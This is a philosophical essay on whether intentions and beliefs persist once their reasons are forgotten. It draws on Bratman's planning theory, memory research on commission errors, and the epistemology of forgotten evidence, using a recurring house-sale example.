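# Whether an intention survives the loss of the reasoning behind it

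## Intentions, plans and the ways their reasons can be lost

An intention often lasts longer than the reasoning that produced it. A person may make a decision and act on it months later without working through the question again. Sometimes she couldn't work through it again, because she has forgotten her reasons or can no longer follow them. Philosophers of action, who study what it is to act for a reason, ask what becomes of the intention then. The same question arises for economists who model forgetful decision makers and for computer scientists who build programs that form plans and carry them out.

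Suppose that in March a woman spends two weeks studying the housing market. She compares recent sales, reads forecasts, works out what she would pay in rent, and decides to sell her house in September. In September, she remembers the decision and the two weeks of study, but not why the study led her to sell rather than stay.

Her intention is a state of being settled on selling, which normally leads her to sell without deliberating again. It belongs to a plan, a set of linked intentions, usually incomplete, in which some serve as means to others. For example, she also intends to ring an estate agent in August and to find a flat to rent. The plan's rationale consists of the considerations and inferences on which she adopted it, in this case her conclusions in March about prices, rents and her own finances. She reconsiders if she reopens the question of whether to sell, even if nothing changes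 as a result. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani distinguishes reconsideration from revision, which is the repair of the rest of the plan after a change of mind. In his example, a traveller has booked trains and a hotel for a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near home. The traveller reconsiders by asking again which show to attend, and revises the plan by cancelling the hotel after choosing the concert. If the owner looks at the September listings, thinks the matter over and still sells, she has reconsidered without revising her plan.

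### What an intention does

One traditional approach reduces intentions to desires and beliefs. On this view, when someone raises an arm to hail a cab, the intention is nothing more than the right connection between the movement, the desire for a cab and the belief that raising the arm will bring one. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) started instead with intentions about the future, treated them as elements of partial plans, and asked what role they play in a person's later thinking.

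One function of an intention is to settle a question. From March onwards, the owner treats the sale as settled and takes it for granted in her other thinking. She then has to work out how to sell, since she cannot do so without an agent, a price and somewhere to go. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* describes a rational demand that a planner fill in her plan as time passes, at least as far as she believes is now necessary for carrying it out. The owner can therefore leave the estate agent for later in March, but not in late August.

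Her intention also rules out some options. Plans have to be consistent with each other and with the planner's beliefs, so when a colleague offers in June to take the house on a two-year lease that would prevent a sale, she can decline without weighing the rent against other options. Bratman's example is a Sunday evening flight to San Francisco. He needs a way to the airport, but he can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for those two. When the time comes, the intention normally controls what he does. Until then, he will normally not reconsider it unless some relevant belief or desire changes. Bratman calls this resistance to reconsideration stability.

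Some philosophers answer that the right combination of beliefs and desires could play all these roles, in which case intentions are nothing beyond those beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks the dispute matters little to anyone designing an artificial agent, because a component with a special role in the design deserves separate treatment whatever it is ultimately made of. Similarly, we can ask whether the owner in September still has something that plays these roles without settling what it consists of.

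Little of this requires the rationale. The owner needs only the content of her intention to treat the sale as settled, turn down the lease and list the house when September comes. Choosing means is harder without the rationale. Suppose one buyer makes a low offer with cash this week, and another makes a higher offer but still has to arrange a mortgage. If she wanted to sell to pay off a debt by October, she should take the cash; if she wanted the best price before a fall in the market, she might wait. An owner who has forgotten why she wanted to sell still has a plan, but she can no longer complete it as well as she could have in March.

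Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance instead of deciding when the moment arrives. Deliberation takes time and other resources, which may be short at the moment of action, and people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later conduct. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, illustrates the point about resources by imagining an agent who can deliberate under perfect conditions whenever she likes. She could pursue long projects without deciding anything in advance, because she would expect to reach the same conclusion each time the question came up.

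The owner had two free weeks in March to think about whether to sell, and in September she may have only an evening. According to *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, agents who act over time have deliberative resources that are scarce and unevenly spread, and deciding early lets her use them when she has them. Other people have since made plans around the sale. Her brother has promised a van, and a landlord is holding a flat. The more arrangements depend on the plan, the more she must rethink if she reopens it, because she has to check each alternative to selling against all of them. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, used this idea to design an artificial agent that, by default, rules out options that conflict with its existing plans before it weighs any.

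Limited memory supports the same conclusion. "Sell in September" is much easier to remember over a summer than two weeks of figures, and an agent who had to remember every argument to act on its conclusion would lose much of the benefit of deciding early. Losing the rationale is therefore an ordinary by-product of planning, at least for people with memories like ours.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

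An agent loses the rationale for a plan when she can no longer remember or understand it, whether or not it was sound. In two other cases, she also has a plan but no good reason to offer for it, even though her memory and understanding are intact.

In the original case, the owner has forgotten her rationale. She may try to reconstruct it, and she may recover all of it if she finds her March notes. She at least knows that something is missing, which many people apparently do not. *How reliable is our memory for our own previous intentions* (Jarrett, 2011) describes a study in which a team led by Suzanne Kaasa asked nearly 600 students why they had acquired their most recent music album, then asked them again six months to a year later. Only one in five gave consistent reasons, and the most common change was that new reasons appeared. Among 82 students who answered a third time, accounts changed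 far less between the second and third occasions than between the first and second, so a stable account may not be the original one.

People's accounts of their reasons also change for decisions larger than buying an album. *Misremembering Motives* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) followed 601 people for a year after Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion and asked them four times why they had voted as they did, or would have voted. The great majority dropped reasons they had given earlier or added new ones. When shown a list of thirty reasons at the end, many failed to pick out ones they had given before, which suggests that they had not just left them out for brevity. The study measured whether people's accounts stayed consistent, not whether they were true, and even the first survey came after the result was known. Still, its findings suggest that the owner in the house case is unusually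 self-aware. A more typical owner might sincerely tell the estate agent that she is selling because of the stairs, even if that was not her original reason.

In a variant of the case, the owner has her notes and remembers writing them. In them she compared the price she could get now with the rent that owning the house would save her over fifteen years, discounted the later years at 4 per cent, and concluded that she should sell. In March, with a friend from a bank beside her, she could explain every line. In September she can recite the argument but cannot see why the last line follows. She has forgotten none of the argument, and a better record would help only if she could relearn the arithmetic from it.

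Her puzzlement is hard to interpret. If she has lost a skill that she had in March, it is a reason to doubt her present judgement but not the March argument. But her failure to follow the last line is a reason to distrust the plan if that line was a blunder that her friend's confidence had hidden from her. The two cases may feel the same to her. Ferrero discusses a related case, in which an agent is now too nervous or unfocused to deliberate properly, however much time and information she gets. He argues that she then has a greater need to rely on her earlier decision, but his argument assumes that conditions were good enough when she made it. Dementia can cause a loss of understanding that no rest or teaching will repair.

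Another owner remembers and understands her reasons. She decided to sell because forecasts showed prices falling by winter, but in August the council approves a railway station nearby and prices start to climb. This news is a defeater, new information that removes or outweighs the support for a belief or plan. Not all news about a plan is a defeater. Bratman imagines someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. The higher price may be a reason to reconsider. If he found that he could not get in at all, he would have to reconsider, while hearing that the play was even better than he had thought would only confirm his choice.

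Forgetting the reason for an intention makes it harder to judge how new information bears on it. Suppose interest rates rise in August. If the owner meant to sell her house because she expected fewer buyers next year, the rise is one more reason to sell. If she meant to sell in order to borrow for a larger house, the rise counts against selling. If she has forgotten her reason, she cannot tell which is the case. She can still recognise news that would count against selling for almost any reason, such as a flaw in her title to the house, but she can miss news that defeats only her particular reason.

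An odder case illustrates the remaining condition. In March the owner's aunt offers her £5,000 if, on the first of April, she sincerely intends to sell in September. The aunt can tell whether she has the intention, pays at once, and lets her keep the money whether or not she sells. The offer has the structure of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays for the intention to drink an unpleasant but non-lethal toxin, not for the drinking. Mele's *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* describes agents in that puzzle as seeming to have an excellent reason to intend an act and no reason at all to perform it. Whether someone who sees this clearly can form the intention is a separate problem, but suppose the owner somehow does. In September she remembers the offer in every detail, follows its logic, and has learned nothing that undermines it. She can confirm from memory that the offer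 gave her a reason in April to intend to sell, but it gives her no reason to sell now.

### Three things that "does it survive?" can mean

The question of whether one of these owners' intentions has survived could mean three things. It could mean whether she is still settled on selling, which is about her state of mind. It could mean whether it would be reasonable of her to sell because she decided to, which is about rationality. Or it could mean how confident she should be that selling is still the right course, which is about evidence.

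Whether the owner still intends to sell does not depend on her reasons, at least not directly. In *Memory and Commitment to Do*, Grünbaum distinguishes remembering facts about a past decision from still being committed to the act. If the owner rings the estate agent as a matter of course, she is committed. If she thinks "I seem to have decided to sell; shall I?", she knows about a commitment but may no longer have it, even though she remembers the same things about March in both cases. On Cariani's definition, reconsidering a commitment already undoes it, so if she then sells, she acts on a new intention with the same content as the old one.

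Philosophers disagree about whether going ahead is rational. Ferrero holds that an agent who can give no explicit reason for an act except her past decision may still be justified in relying on that decision, so long as she has no ground to suspect that it was wrong or that she misremembers it. Donald Davidson, whom Bratman quotes, compared an intention for the future to "an interim report" on what seems desirable given what one now believes, and saw no general reason to act on it if that view turns out to be wrong. This fits the owner with the new railway station rather well. It fits the forgetful owner less well, because in September she no longer has a view of the market and knows only that she once had one, which has not turned out to be wrong.

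These questions can have different answers. The owner who has read about the railway station, but has not connected it with her plan, may go on packing boxes, still intending to sell although the case for selling has collapsed. Another owner might find a signed note from March that reads "Decided after two weeks' work: sell in September" and feel no commitment to selling. Her old intention has gone, but the note is decent evidence for selling, and it could be sensible to decide afresh to sell because of it.

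Whether the owner should act on her March decision also depends on whether she can check it, as well as on how confident she is in it. Suppose that selling would leave her £40,000 better off than staying if the decision was right, and £40,000 worse off if it was wrong. Her only offer lapses tonight, and she can learn nothing more before then. If she is 60 per cent confident in the decision, selling has an expected advantage of 0.6 × £40,000 − 0.4 × £40,000, or £8,000, so she may reasonably sell while thinking it quite likely that she is making a mistake. Now suppose she is 95 per cent confident, but has a week to decide and a friend at the bank who kept the calculations and could settle the matter by telephone. A call that would stop a bad sale is worth 0.05 × £40,000, or £2,000, to her in expectation, so it would be careless to sign without calling, even though she is much surer than before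 that selling is right.

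## Remembering a commitment without remembering its reasons

If the owner sells in September without deciding again, she must have kept something in memory since March that is enough to make her act. She has forgotten her reasons, and a record of the decision may not be enough, as the case of the signed note showed.

Grünbaum considers a smaller case, in which someone assembling a complicated Ikea wardrobe stops for lunch and then carries on. The person doesn't reconsider whether she wants a wardrobe, yet resuming the assembly is as much her own rational act as starting it was.

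Memory could make this possible in two ways, which match Grünbaum's distinction between knowing about a past decision and still being committed to it. In the first, she remembers only facts about herself, such as having told herself to start again at two, and has to decide what to do based on them. In the second, which Grünbaum calls the state-transition account, the commitment itself lasts through lunch. It is a standing state while she eats, much as she still believes that Paris is in France while she thinks about something else. It becomes active again when two o'clock comes or she sees the half-built wardrobe, and remembering is this change. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about beliefs, and Sorgiovanni (2020), in *The Role of Memory in Agential Self-Knowledge*, argues that memory keeps a person's commitment to a belief's truth as well as its content.

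She does not need to remember why she wanted a wardrobe in either case, but forgetting the reason matters more in the first, where she has to decide again with less information than she had originally. In the second, she has nothing to decide, so her forgetting need not matter unless something makes her reconsider.

Grünbaum favours the second account because he thinks plans would collapse without it. If memory supplied only facts about past decisions, agents would reconsider each decision whenever they remembered it, and their intentions would not be stable.

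### Leonard Shelby and Otto's notebook

Leonard Shelby, the main character of Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*, can no longer form long-term memories, so he leaves himself notes and photographs. Grünbaum imagines him reading the note "Find him and kill him". Shelby cannot tell whether it records an intention, an intention he has already carried out, an order for somebody else or shorthand for some fact. He also doesn't know who "him" is. He may believe that his past self wanted something done, but he still has to work out what it was and whether to do it.

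Shelby lacks both the context of the note and the commitment behind it, and a better note would supply only the context. "I, Leonard, decided on 3 May to ring the garage about the brakes, and have not done it yet" leaves little to interpret, but he would still have to decide whether to ring. Grünbaum makes the same point with an "internalist Shelby", who has an inner record of everything he decided but no special memory for commitments. He still has to assess each record as a message. If inner records are not enough, external notes won't be either. Grünbaum concludes that calendars and electronic reminders seem insufficient for stable intentions in an agent who has no internal memory for them.

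A well-known case seems to count against his view. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and sets off for 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is intact, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has it with him, consults it easily, and automatically accepts what he reads there.

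"The Extended Mind" argues that Otto's notebook holds his belief about the museum's address, while his wish to see the exhibition is in his head. Suppose he also writes "Thursday: go to the exhibition", and on Thursday he reads the entry and leaves the house as automatically as he accepts the address. By the same reasoning, the notebook held his intention. Grünbaum claims that a message from the past should make its reader deliberate, but this does not fit Otto, who questions his notebook no more than Inga questions her memory.

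However, Otto goes straight out only because he is already committed, or at least habituated, to following the decisions recorded in his notebook. He cannot keep that commitment only in the notebook. Without an internal commitment, he would read "always follow this notebook" as Shelby reads his notes, and would have to decide whether to obey. Some internal commitment must therefore survive, although a single general one can support any number of entries. Grünbaum's conclusion holds for an agent with no internal memory for commitments, but it implies little about ordinary people with calendars. The owner could leave the whole sale to her diary, as long as she still treats the diary as settling what she does.

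Intentions also need more upkeep than addresses. The address stays correct after Otto has used it, but a reminder to take a tablet becomes dangerous once he has taken it, so he has to cross the reminder off. Someone relying on memory alone has to do something equivalent.

### Stored intentions or fresh valuations

In both of Grünbaum's accounts, a past decision helps to explain what a person does later. In *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture*, Chandra Sripada (2025) gives past decisions a much smaller role. *Beyond Deliberation*, one of three abstracts on the dispute for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, summarises Sripada's valuationism as the view that agents act on representations of value, which they consult at each decision, and that intentions explain little. On this view, the woman returns to the wardrobe after lunch because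 finishing it still looks better to her than leaving the pieces on the floor. She keeps to her project because her options and their values stay much the same from one choice to the next.

Much of the support for this picture comes from reinforcement learning, a family of models in which an agent makes choices and corrects its estimates when the outcomes differ from what it expected. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) uses these models to argue against two claims it attributes to Bratman. The first is that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation. The second is that forming an intention moves the agent from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. An agent that keeps correcting its estimates may never reach a point where its end is settled.

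A valuation can outlast its grounds as easily as a commitment can. If two weeks of study left the owner with a strong sense that selling is the better option, she may still have it in September without remembering a single price. She could then sell without any stored intention. The two views predict different behavior when selling no longer attracts her as much as some alternative. She should then keep to the plan, at least for a while, if she is committed to it, but not if she is acting on a fresh valuation.

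*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* builds its argument on such a case. Someone must do something burdensome before Friday. She can put it off each day, but the longer she waits, the greater the risk that something unforeseen will stop her. According to the abstract, psychological studies have found that people in this position can plan to act early in the week and then do so.

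Invented numbers illustrate the difficulty for a valuationist. Suppose she rates the act as 10 points bad on the day she does it but only 7 when she imagines it on any later day, and she counts the added risk from each day's delay as 2 points. On Sunday, Monday looks best, at 7 points against 9 for Tuesday. On Monday, acting is 10 points bad and waiting until Tuesday is 7 + 2 = 9, so a fresh comparison favors waiting. The same is true on Tuesday and Wednesday, and she acts on Thursday because missing the deadline would be far worse. If she decides on Sunday and her intention holds, she acts on Monday.

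The abstract considers three replies in defense of reinforcement learning. The first is that choices reveal preferences, so anyone who acts on Monday did not find the act burdensome. This protects the theory by making it compatible with whatever she does. The second is that she takes account of the growing risk and adopts a higher-level policy of acting early. The third is that she might simulate the whole sequence in advance and come to treat it as a single unit. The abstract argues that none of these replies explains how people can plan a burdensome act and then do it when they could easily postpone it.

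The second reply is stronger than that verdict suggests. In the invented example, an agent who can predict her own delays knows on Tuesday that waiting means waiting until Thursday, for a total burden of 7 + 4 = 11, so she acts on Tuesday, when the burden is 10. She needs only her present valuations and a forecast of later ones to do this, so evidence that people act early doesn't settle the matter. It would be more telling if people acted on the day they had planned even when a fresh comparison favoured the next day. If the valuationist explains this by a policy that the agent keeps despite her present valuations, that policy looks very much like a stored intention.

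*Beyond Deliberation* combines the two views. In its example, a woman decides on a career and never reconsiders. Months later, without any decisive news, the plan motivates her less because she remembers disappointments more vividly and finds the imagined future less appealing. The abstract suggests that memory has been changing her intention while she was not thinking about it. Replaying past experiences can change how much she values the plan, her feelings about it can shift, and its content can become more abstract as she forgets details. She deliberates only when the accumulated change is large enough to be worth the effort.

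In this account, intentions still filter options, which is how the owner could turn down the two-year lease without weighing it. A mechanism that responded only to value could not have excluded the lease for conflicting with her intention, and might have kept it if she valued it highly. But the filter can change as the intention becomes more abstract. If "sell this house in September" has faded by summer into "stop living in this house", it no longer rules out the lease. An owner who remembered that she needed the money from a sale would notice the change, but one who had forgotten might think she was carrying out her original plan. The abstract supports its account of memory with existing research and reports no new experiment on intentions, so how often this happens is an open question.

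### What experiments on prospective memory have found

Psychologists call remembering to do things prospective memory. Goschke and Kuhl (1993), in *Representation of Intentions*, had people memorise two texts, each describing a simple activity, and told them which activity they would later have to carry out. Before carrying it out, participants took a recognition test, and they responded faster to words from that activity's text than to words from the other. The difference remained when the experimenters prevented extra rehearsal, and when participants expected to recall both texts at the end. It did not appear when participants were only going to watch someone else perform the activity.

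The comparison with watching is the most relevant here. If people stored their intentions simply as facts about the future, an activity they were going to watch might have been just as accessible as one they were going to perform. The result fits the idea that people remember their own commitments differently. But the evidence is indirect, because recognition speed measures how accessible the content of an intention is, not whether the person is committed to it. Freeman and Ellis (2003), in *The representation of delayed intentions*, explored whether the effect comes from the action itself rather than from a special status for intentions. Meilan, in *Activation and Deactivation Processes in the Postponed Intention Paradigm*, reproduced the effect before participants acted but found that it disappeared afterwards, so it also depends on whether the task is still to be done.

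*A new cognitive model of long-term memory for intentions* (Grünbaum, Oren and Kyllingsbæk, 2021) describes retrieval mathematically as a random race between several stored intentions that might be relevant at the time. In this model, someone can fail to do what she intended because another intention won the race, even though the first was still in her memory.

Other experiments test what happens once the reason for acting has gone. Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012), in *Whoops, I Did It Again*, asked 73 students and 72 people aged 62 to 87 to press the Q key whenever one of two words, such as "corn" or "dancer", appeared during another task. The experimenters later told them that they no longer needed to do this. When the words came up again, 26 per cent of the older adults and 10 per cent of the students pressed Q at least once, which psychologists call a commission error. An accidental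 press was unlikely, because participants had to keep their left hand in their lap and reach across with their right. The age difference remained when the researchers left out anyone who had reported possible confusion about the instructions.

Errors were most common when the words had a brightly coloured background and the surrounding task was the same as before. Scullin et al. (2020) report in *Structural Correlates of Commission Errors in Prospective Memory* that about a quarter of young adults and half of older adults had made at least one error under those conditions. In *Failing to forget*, Scullin and Bugg argue that people make these errors when the word brings the old intention to mind unprompted and they fail to hold back the response.

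Bugg and Scullin (2013), in *Controlling Intentions*, found that people who had practised a response were better at stopping than people who had never performed it, contrary to what one might expect. They gave 53 students the same intention, to press Q when certain words appeared, but showed the words four times to one group and never to the other. Both groups then read an instruction, in capital letters, that the task was finished and that they should not perform it again. When the words appeared later, nobody who had already pressed Q for them did so again, but 56 per cent of the other group pressed it at least once. In a second experiment the figures were 0 and 46 per cent. A third group, told before the first block that the task was cancelled, made errors at a rate of 40 per cent. Continued vigilance is unlikely to explain their errors, because they seem to have stopped watching for the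 words. They responded faster on ordinary trials than those still waiting for the words (663 against 725 milliseconds).

In a further experiment with 40 students, only one of the two words appeared in the first block. Later, 10 per cent made an error when the first old word they saw was the one they had already responded to, compared with 35 per cent when it was the other word. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that acting on an intention mostly switches off the link between a particular cue and the act, and leaves the links to other cues in place.

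These results are hard to square with the view that people act on values learned from outcomes, since those who made the most errors had never pressed Q for a word and so had no outcome to learn from. A valuationist could answer that the original instruction gave the response a value, which the later instruction failed to remove. The results are no easier to explain as surviving commitments, because someone who understands that the task is over is presumably no longer settled on pressing Q. She has kept a link between a cue and an act, which neither of Grünbaum's accounts describes. If the owner decides in August not to sell, she may still reach for the telephone on the first of September, since she has never acted on her plan and such plans proved the hardest to switch off.

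Old intentions can also come back without causing an error. In *The Failure of Deactivating Intentions*, Walser, Fischer and Goschke (2012) had 12 students sort digits as odd or even and press the space bar when a digit had a special feature, which changed in each block. When the previous block's feature reappeared, the students took an average of 842 milliseconds to sort the digit, compared with 716 milliseconds for digits that looked equally unusual but had never required pressing the space bar. The gap shrank from 170 milliseconds in the first half of a block to 83 in the second.

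In *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions*, Möschl, Fischer and colleagues (2020) review 36 studies and conclude that people deactivate finished intentions gradually, and sometimes incompletely. Most of the studies had only 9 to 40 participants per condition or study, and commission errors, in which people repeat an intended action they have already completed, did not appear in every study. Researchers largely don't know how often people make these errors in everyday life.

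But participants in these commission-error experiments didn't have to forget a reason. They pressed Q because an experimenter had asked them to, and then learned that the request no longer applied, so they are closer to the owner who hears about the railway station than to the one who has forgotten her calculations. The experiments also tested single key presses over a few minutes, rather than plans that people had adopted for their own reasons and kept for months. A direct test would follow people who had made such plans and since forgotten why, and record whether they carried them out or reconsidered when the time came.

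## Beliefs and proofs whose grounds have been forgotten

In September the owner still has her plan, and she still believes that selling will leave her better off than staying. She can no longer remember the evidence that led her to this belief. Philosophers who study knowledge call this the problem of forgotten evidence.

The standard example comes from Alvin Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999). Sally reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her health. A year later she still believes it but cannot remember where she learned it, and she has come across no further evidence about it. Goldman holds that her belief is still justified. In a second version, Sally read the claim in the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid that gave her no good reason to believe it, and she has forgotten that source too. Goldman holds that her belief is unjustified in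 this case, even though she is just as confident in it.

Philosophers mostly agree about the belief formed from the newspaper, but they disagree about the one formed from the tabloid. Dogramaci, in *Forget and Forgive* (2015), counts Goldman, Tyler Burge and Michael Huemer among those who think that a badly formed belief stays irrational after its holder forgets how she formed it. Gilbert Harman, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman think that such a belief can become rational. Many of the philosophers he lists give no argument and only report what seems clear to them. The answer matters to the owner because, if her two weeks of study in March relied on a crank's newsletter, she has no way of knowing it now.

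### Keeping a belief until something counts against it

In *Change in View* (1986), Harman argues that people may keep a belief until they have positive reason to think that their grounds for it were bad. People take in far more evidence than they could store, and keeping track of what supports each belief would clutter their minds. If they had to give up every belief whose grounds they could not produce, they would lose most of their beliefs, which is absurd. Sally may therefore keep her belief about broccoli whichever publication she read, and has to give it up only if she learns that it came from the tabloid.

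The argument infers that people need not do something from the fact that they cannot do it. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, uses Harman to illustrate the pitfalls of reasoning that one of two methods for revising beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. Nobody can keep all her beliefs consistent either, yet an inconsistency is still a fault. Sally also doesn't have to choose between keeping the belief at full strength and dropping it. She could believe it a little less firmly once she notices that she has lost the source, and she needs no record of her grounds to do that.

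Some philosophers go further than Harman and hold that believing something gives a person some justification for it, a thesis described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*. This is hard to accept in the tabloid case, where Sally would have gained justification for a groundless claim just by coming to believe it. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, suggests a more modest reading of Harman's principle, on which the lack of any past sign that a belief is false is a reason to keep it. How good a reason it is must depend on how often the belief could have been shown to be wrong. Sally catches the last bus every week, so she would have found out by now if she were wrong about its time, but her belief about broccoli has never been tested in this way.

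Harman supports his picture of memory with experiments on belief perseverance, people's tendency to keep believing something after its basis has been discredited. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. As Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) recount in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, participants tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then explained to some participants that these results were false and randomly assigned. The participants understood and accepted this, but the false results still strongly influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the task and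 overheard the explanation also kept their first impressions of the performers. A fuller debriefing, in which the experimenters discussed perseverance itself, generally removed the participants' mistaken views of themselves.

According to Doyle, Harman took such experiments to show that people do not keep track of which of their beliefs support which. A participant who is told that her score was invented doesn't notice that her opinion of her ability rested on it. On Harman's principle, she should give up the opinion once she notices. The success of the fuller debriefing fits this reading if it worked by pointing out a connection she had missed.

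Anderson and colleagues tested a different explanation on seventy Stanford undergraduates. Sixty of them read about two firefighters, one successful and one not. The records suggested to half of these students that risk-takers make better firefighters, and to the other half that they make worse ones. Each student wrote a page explaining the connection, and forty of the sixty then learned that the experimenters had made up the crucial details. Everyone estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option on a test. The other ten students, who had not seen this evidence, estimated that successful firefighters would choose it about 26 percentage points more often.

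If the debriefing had worked, both debriefed groups should have returned to roughly that figure. Those who had read the records favouring risk put the gap at 36 points, and those who had read the opposite put it at about −1. Without debriefing, the figures were 52 and −14. The difference between the two groups was therefore 37 points with debriefing and 66 without, so more than half of it remained after students were told the records were fictitious. Groups of ten and twenty students can give only a rough estimate, however.

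Anderson and colleagues think that the written explanations were partly responsible for the belief's persistence. A student who has worked out that bold people act faster in a burning building still has that thought after learning that the records were false. If they are right, she has a new ground for her belief and may know that the old one is gone. In that case, Harman overestimated how strongly the persistence of beliefs supports the view that people lose track of their grounds.

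Discredited beliefs do not always persist. *Unringing the bell* reports a study in which 52 per cent of participants believed that a false event had happened to them before debriefing, and 6.8 per cent believed it immediately afterwards. Apparent memories of the event faded more slowly. Before debriefing, 13.8 per cent of participants had them, compared with 11 per cent immediately afterwards and 6 per cent of those who answered again three days later.

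The participants in the firefighter experiment had received the refutation minutes earlier. Sally is in a worse position, because Harman's safeguard relies on knowledge she has lost. If she reads next week that the tabloid invents its health stories, she will not connect the news with her belief about broccoli. Under Harman's view she may then keep the belief, even though she has just read evidence that should have made her give it up.

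### Whether a lost source still matters

Burge gives memory a larger role in *Content Preservation* (1993). Someone at line forty of a proof may use a result from line three without still having the argument for it in mind. She uses it without first arguing that she seems to remember proving it and that her memory is usually sound. If she needed such an argument, it would also take time and rely on memory, so she could never finish a long piece of reasoning. Burge concludes that memory can preserve a result together with her right to rely on it. He calls this kind of right entitlement, and she can have it without being able to state what supports it.

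This gives both of Goldman's verdicts. Sally keeps her support if she read the newspaper, but has none if she read the tabloid, because the tabloid never gave her any. It also suggests an answer to the problem of forgotten defeat, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists beside the problem of forgotten evidence. Suppose the newspaper withdrew its article last summer, and Sally read the notice, kept believing the article, and then forgot the notice too. If memory only preserves support, forgetting the notice cannot restore the support she lost when she read it. Harman's principle, however, seems to let her keep her belief, because she no longer has any reason to think her grounds were bad.

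Burge's view is less useful to Sally. Her entitlement to her belief depends on a fact she can't access, so a reader of the tabloid will keep believing the claim about broccoli even if she sincerely wants to believe only what she is entitled to believe. The view may still be right as an appraisal of how Sally acquired her belief.

Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, and Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (both 2015), hold that what it is rational for a person to believe at a time depends only on her state of mind at that time. Two people whose minds are exactly alike now should therefore believe the same things, even if their pasts differ. A forgotten source makes no difference unless it has left some trace in the person's mind. Someone who has forgotten her source can still treat the fact that she once believed something as evidence, much as she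 would treat another person's opinion, and weigh it by how reliable she thinks she was.

Suppose she knows that four-fifths of the health claims she remembers came from good sources, which are right nine times in ten, and the rest from bad ones, which are right four times in ten. If she has forgotten where a claim came from, her confidence in it should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80 per cent, whether she read it in the newspaper or the tabloid. A friend who remembered the source would be 90 per cent confident in a claim from the newspaper and 40 per cent confident in one from the tabloid.

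Goldman meant his cases as objections to views of this type. Sakuragi, in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*, replies that they pose an apparent dilemma only on a naive picture of how someone retains a belief after irreversibly forgetting its evidence. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, agree with Hedden and Moss about Sally's two beliefs. According to Dogramaci, they suggest that a remembered belief can be supported by a background belief that most of one's beliefs have turned out to be accurate. They also observe that a belief like the tabloid reader's would not be knowledge even if it were true, because it would be true only by luck.

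Dogramaci objects that the background belief has no independent support. Any reason Sally could give for thinking that her past beliefs were mostly accurate would have to come from beliefs of the same kind. He allows that she might reasonably hold the background belief by default, without positive reasons. But if she can, it isn't obvious why she cannot hold the belief about broccoli by default too, as Harman says she can.

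The dispute depends partly on what remembering is. Sorgiovanni contrasts two models. On the testimony model, Sally receives a claim from memory, as she might from a friend, and then accepts or rejects it. On the judgment model, to remember that Madrid is the capital of Spain is already to endorse it. He argues that the testimony model conflicts with rational norms about how the basis of a belief may change over time. If he is right, Hedden and Moss misdescribe ordinary remembering when they liken a person's earlier beliefs to other people's opinions. But Sally can endorse a claim on bad grounds as easily as on good ones, so the judgment model does not settle what to say about the tabloid case.

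### The use of calling a belief irrational

Dogramaci tries to settle the dispute by asking what people gain from calling one another's beliefs irrational. In his example, Joe, a coffee addict, knowingly talked himself into believing that coffee is healthy because he wanted it to be, and has since forgotten how he came to believe it. If forgetting has made the belief rational, Joe has laundered it, as a criminal launders money. If the belief is still irrational, Joe is stuck in a rut, because he has no evidence against it and no reason to revise it. Even new evidence may not fully correct the belief, because he will weigh it from a starting point that was too favourable to coffee and will keep some of his excess confidence.

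People depend on what others tell them, so they benefit when others form beliefs reliably. They can often encourage this by pointing out that a source or method is unreliable. That fails with someone who uses the faulty method to judge the method itself. Dogramaci imagines a gambler who thinks that after a run of reds the roulette wheel is due to land on black. When a friend shows her how much she has lost, she concludes that her luck is due to turn. Calling her irrational may still change how she forms beliefs, since people tend to do less of what others criticise. Dogramaci takes this to be the distinctive purpose of such criticism.

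Calling Joe's current belief irrational achieves nothing. If nobody tells him that it came from wishful thinking, he cannot connect the criticism with any habit of his. If somebody does tell him, he learns that the belief is unreliable, and the word "irrational" adds nothing. Anyone who wants to warn other people against wishful thinking can criticise what Joe did at the time. Dogramaci infers that the word does not apply to Joe's current belief.

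Dogramaci considers an objection about a woman he calls Sneaky, who remembers her wishful thinking but pretends to have forgotten it. The objection is that criticising everyone in Joe's position would be sure to catch her. Dogramaci answers that people can criticise both Joe and Sneaky when they can't tell them apart, and only Sneaky when they can.

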